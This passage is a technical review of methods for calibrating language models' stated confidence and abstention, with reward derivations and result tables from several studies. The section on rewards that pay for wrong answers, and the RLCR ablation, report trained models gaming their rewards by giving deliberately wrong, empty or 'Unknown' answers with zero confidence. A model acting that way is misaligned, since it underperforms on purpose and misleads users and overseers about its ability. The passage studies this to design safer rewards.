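*Rewarding Doubt* uses a proper scoring rule instead. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, have the model answer first and then treat the answer as fixed. The model next states a confidence q and earns log q if the answer is right or log(1 − q) if it is wrong. When the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

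p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q).

The expected reward has slope p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero at q = p, so the expected reward is highest when the model states the true probability. In practice, the model picks a whole number from 0 to 10, and the method keeps q slightly away from 0 and 1 because the logarithm of zero is infinite. The reward affects only the confidence, so the model can't increase its reward by giving a worse answer.

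They compared this with several other methods on trivia questions, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through preference training.

| Method | ECE | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence, no further training | 0.346 | 0.59 | 63.1% |
| PPO-M | 0.326 | 0.53 | 57.5% |
| PPO-C | 0.361 | 0.54 | 52.6% |
| Sample agreement | 0.113 | 0.82 | 62.2% |
| Trained probe | 0.019 | 0.82 | 59.3% |
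| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.86 | 63.1% |

Rewarding Doubt greatly improved calibration and discrimination. PPO-M and PPO-C barely changed the ECE and had a lower AUC than the untrained model. Their accuracy was also lower, so the comparison may reflect other differences between the models. The probe was about as well calibrated as Rewarding Doubt and left the language model unchanged, so on familiar questions the main advantage of retraining over the probe was better discrimination.

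The benefits carried over only partly to new questions. On medical exam questions, the ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 and the AUC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. Both results were better than the probe's. On commonsense questions, the AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but the ECE stayed at about 0.29. A developer would therefore still need labels from the new task to set a threshold.

#### Scoring the answer and the confidence together

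*RLCR* (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) trains the answer at the same time. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give 1 point for a correct answer and subtract the squared error of the stated confidence. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². The expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

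The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true probability. It then earns p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. On the melting-point question, "tungsten" with confidence 0.62 earns 0.38 on average, and "rhenium" with confidence 0.33 earns 0.11. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 earns nothing.

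The point for a correct answer is essential. Without it, a model that states its honest confidence receives p² − p on average, which is −0.24 for tungsten, so it would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues removed the point and trained the whole response, accuracy fell to zero. The model was perfectly calibrated because it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

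#### Why absolute error doesn't work

Squaring the error matters too. Sahoo proposes, but did not test, a penalty equal to the absolute difference between the confidence and the outcome. Its expected size is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q.

This is linear in q, so the penalty is smallest at q = 1 if p is above 1/2 and at q = 0 if p is below it. For tungsten, stating the true 0.62 gives an average penalty of 0.47, while claiming certainty gives 0.38. Training on this penalty would therefore push the model to claim certainty whenever an answer was more likely right than wrong, which would make a 0.9 threshold useless.

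Sahoo also suggests limiting how much the ECE can rise during training. A model could meet that limit by using its overall accuracy as the confidence score for every answer, like the flat score in the first section.

#### What RLCR repaired

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs during training so that the model faced uncertainty. The table compares RLCR with an ordinary correctness reward, on HotpotQA and averaged over six other datasets. The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

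| Training and score | ECE | AUC | Accuracy | ECE, other datasets | AUC, other datasets | Accuracy, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning, verbalized | 0.53 | 0.54 | 39.7% | 0.40 | 0.54 | 53.3% |
| Correctness reward, verbalized | 0.37 | 0.50 | 63.0% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 53.9% |
| Correctness reward, token probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 63.0% | 0.42 | 0.60 | 53.9% |
| Correctness reward, classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 63.0% | 0.24 | 0.58 | 53.9% |
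| RLCR, verbalized | 0.03 | 0.69 | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 56.2% |

RLCR made verbalized confidence useful with almost no loss of accuracy. But on HotpotQA, the token probability of the ordinary model's answer had a slightly higher AUC. That probability's ECE was poor only because nobody had recalibrated it, which a fitted map could have done without retraining the language model. The case for RLCR is stronger on the other datasets, where its AUC was clearly the highest, but an ECE of 0.21 is still too high for a developer to use the stated numbers directly as probabilities.

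Most of the improvement came from RLCR's reward, not from the analysis of its uncertainty that the model writes before rating its confidence. Asking the ordinary model for the same analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without the analysis reached 0.09. Removing the analysis from RLCR shortened the average response from 249 tokens to 113.

On mathematics, RLCR had an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the classifier. A version that was first trained to imitate 500 written analyses matched the classifier, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, below plain RLCR's 50.9%. It often found the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

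The training started from a base model, so these main results are about preventing damage. A test on OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which had already been through preference training, is more relevant to repair. On HotpotQA, the ECE was 0.09 with RLCR and 0.38 with a correctness reward, but the AUC was only 0.58 with RLCR and 0.51 with the correctness reward. On the other datasets, the AUCs were 0.65 and 0.53. RLCR therefore restored much of the calibration, but the model's confidence still ranked answers poorly on HotpotQA, the task it was trained on.

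The timing of confidence training may also matter. When Damani and colleagues took the model trained for correctness and then rewarded only its confidence, its ECE fell to 0.08, but its AUC rose only from 0.50 to 0.53. They suggest that the earlier training may have left a poor starting point. In Rewarding Doubt, Bani-Harouni and colleagues got much better results with a similar method, but they used a different model and simpler questions, so the two studies can't show how often confidence training works when it comes after correctness training.

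RLCR calibrates only the confidence the model states. Like an ordinary correctness reward, it encourages sharp token probabilities and similar samples, so prediction sets built from either would need separate calibration.

#### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Other ways of combining correctness and confidence can reward deliberate mistakes. Suppose the squared error in RLCR counts double. With honest confidence, the expected reward is then 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 1/2, so a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near zero earns more. If the penalty is the log score instead, a deliberately wrong answer earns more whenever p is below about 0.65. For tungsten, an honest answer earns 0.15 with the doubled squared error but −0.04 with the log score, so under the log score the model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose.

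*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple test for this problem. A reward that is highest at honest confidence never favors a deliberate mistake if, when the stated confidence is near zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR meets this condition because both earn 0 there, but the version with the doubled error doesn't, because a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one 0.

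They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with 13 rewards to test whether models exploit this in practice. The table shows accuracy for six of those rewards. The reduced version of HotpotQA gives the model fewer source paragraphs and, for the hard questions, leaves out relevant ones.

| Reward | Hard BigMath | Medium DeepMath | Reduced HotpotQA, easy | Reduced HotpotQA, hard | Full HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
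| Correctness only | 32.3% | 39.4% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RLCR | 31.2% | 38.0% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Correctness, doubled squared error | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness, log score | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Brier–log hybrid | 31.7% | 22.6% | 61.1% | 19.2% | 64.4% |

The model exploited the unsafe rewards in some settings. On reduced HotpotQA, with the doubled error, it lost more than half of its correct answers to hard questions but only about a sixth of those to easy ones. This fits the theory, because a deliberate mistake raises the reward only when the model is likely to be wrong anyway. Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On full HotpotQA, the unsafe rewards did almost no harm. Damani and colleagues had also found that a log version of RLCR kept most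 of its accuracy on HotpotQA, although it stopped giving valid answers in an artificial guessing task. A developer who tests on only one dataset of fairly easy questions could therefore miss the fault.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee good training either. The Brier–log hybrid gives a reward of q for a right answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one. This doesn't encourage deliberate mistakes, yet accuracy on medium DeepMath questions fell from 39% to 23%.

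The hybrid might still appeal to a developer because it penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. In the tungsten example, stating 0.82 instead of 0.62 lowers the expected reward by 0.084, while stating 0.42 lowers it by 0.039. Under RLCR, either change lowers it by 0.04. Across most of the datasets and models tested, rewards that penalized overconfidence more produced less overconfident models.

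Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, in which a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points at threshold t. Suppose t varies at random, and a gate lets the model answer whenever its stated confidence q is above t. Averaging the gate's score over t gives a reward with no incentive for deliberate mistakes. If the weight on each t is 2(1 − t), a right answer earns 2q − q² and a wrong one −q², which is the RLCR reward. Only 1% of that weight is on thresholds above 0.9. The hybrid weights all thresholds equally, so it puts 10% there and gives a stronger incentive for accuracy at the confidence levels that a strict gate requires.

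### Stating the threshold in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues' proposal lets the model decide whether to answer, so it needs no labels, token probabilities or retraining. It works only if the model treats abstention as a possible reply, estimates its chance of being right and compares that estimate with the stated threshold.

Moon's experiments show that a model can abstain often without making that comparison. In the tests from the first section, adding the "I abstain" line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. The line also raised abstention from 4% to 54% when the prompt stated no threshold.

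The models were also sometimes inconsistent on individual questions. Without the line, they abstained at one threshold but answered at a stricter one on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on 40% for the worst version. No fixed belief about the chance of being right could justify this. Small changes in wording had larger effects than the threshold. The abstention rate was 9% when the prompt asked for a brief reply at a threshold of 0.75, and 55% when it allowed abstention without giving a threshold.

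#### Moving the threshold into code

Moon compared the "I abstain" line with a threshold outside the model. The model answered every question, and a program accepted each answer whose recalibrated P(True) was above the threshold. The table gives averages over the 12 versions. The points are calculated from the published scores using the scoring rule from the first section.

| Threshold | Answer rate, prompt | Answer rate, program | Accuracy of answers, prompt | Accuracy of answers, program | Points per question, prompt | Points per question, program |
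|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.05 | 0.01 |

The program's answer rate fell as the threshold rose, while the prompt's barely changed. The program's advantage was clear at 0.5, where it scored higher for all 12 versions. At 0.75 the difference was too small to distinguish from zero, and at 0.9 the program did only slightly better than abstaining on everything. A gate that accepted every correct answer and rejected every wrong one would have earned about 0.47 points per question at every threshold, so the program still missed most of the possible benefit.

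The test setup also favored the program, because its labels came from the same pool of questions as the test. With labels from TriviaQA and test questions from PopQA, it scored 0.28 points per question below the prompt at a threshold of 0.75, with no clear difference at 0.5. When the datasets were swapped, the program scored 0.21 points above the prompt at 0.5, with no clear difference at 0.75.

#### Training the model to follow the threshold

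Moon also fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain according to the stated threshold. The training examples used thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and recalibrated P(True) determined which questions the model should answer. The fine-tuned model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 and 1% at 0.75, but only 17% at the looser threshold of 0.3, which it had not seen in training.

A second version, trained on four thresholds, responded better to changes in the threshold. It answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" made both versions answer about 93% of questions at 0.75. A developer who relied on this training could lose most of the abstention by changing an unrelated instruction, which wouldn't happen with a threshold enforced in code. These experiments used one fine-tuning method on a small model, so they don't show that better training would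 fail.

### Do models use their confidence when they abstain?

Kumaran and colleagues argue that models use their internal confidence to decide when to abstain. They first had GPT-4o answer 1,000 four-option questions and recorded its confidence. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. When its first-round confidence was 0.1 higher, GPT-4o was about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain in the second round. Confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or subject did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 0.77, although the prompt gave no threshold.

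To test whether confidence has a causal effect on abstention, researchers changed the internal state of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They subtracted the average hidden state on 25 low-confidence questions from the average on 25 high-confidence ones, then added or subtracted a multiple of this difference while the model processed 500 other questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of the questions with the strongest shift toward low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest shift toward high confidence.

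This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers chose the high- and low-confidence questions by the gap between the probabilities of the best answer and the abstention option. The difference in hidden states may therefore partly represent a tendency to choose the abstention option, and adding that difference could change abstention directly rather than through confidence. The correlation in GPT-4o doesn't have this problem, because the first round had no abstention option.

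A model can also use its confidence poorly when deciding whether to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69%, up from 64% when it had to answer everything. Its recalibrated token probabilities had an AUC of 0.90, which means that accepting the same number of answers, starting with the most confident, would have given an accuracy of at least 81%.

#### How both findings can hold

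Confidence can affect a model's decisions even if the stated threshold doesn't. Suppose a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 77%, regardless of the threshold in the prompt. Changing its confidence would change its decisions, as Kumaran and colleagues found, but changing the stated threshold would have no effect, as Moon found.

Moon's results fit this explanation. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered fewer than one question in ten, but more than 80% of those answers were right. When they had to answer every question, they got about 47% right. The models were fairly good at choosing which questions to answer, even though the threshold barely changed how many they answered.

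The two studies differ on whether stated thresholds have any effect. Kumaran and colleagues varied the threshold from 0 to 100%, and GPT-4o abstained more as it rose but followed it only loosely. According to their fitted model, when GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a stated threshold of 46%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% would increase its chance of abstaining on such a question from about 53% to 80%, whereas a language model that followed the instruction exactly would go from 0% to 100%. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%, although with four options the most likely answer always has a probability of at least 25%.

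Model size may explain part of the difference, since Moon's main tests used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. But size alone isn't enough, because in two 32-billion-parameter models that Moon tested with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased abstention by only about 1 point.

The prompts differed too. Kumaran and colleagues told the model to estimate its confidence silently, compare it with the threshold, and choose option 5, consulting an expert system, if its confidence was too low. Kalai and colleagues' wording includes the scoring rule but not these steps. Even with the more explicit prompt, Gemma 3 27B almost never abstained at thresholds below 80%. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. No model appears in both studies, so running the explicit prompt on Moon's models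 would help separate the effect of the wording from that of the model.
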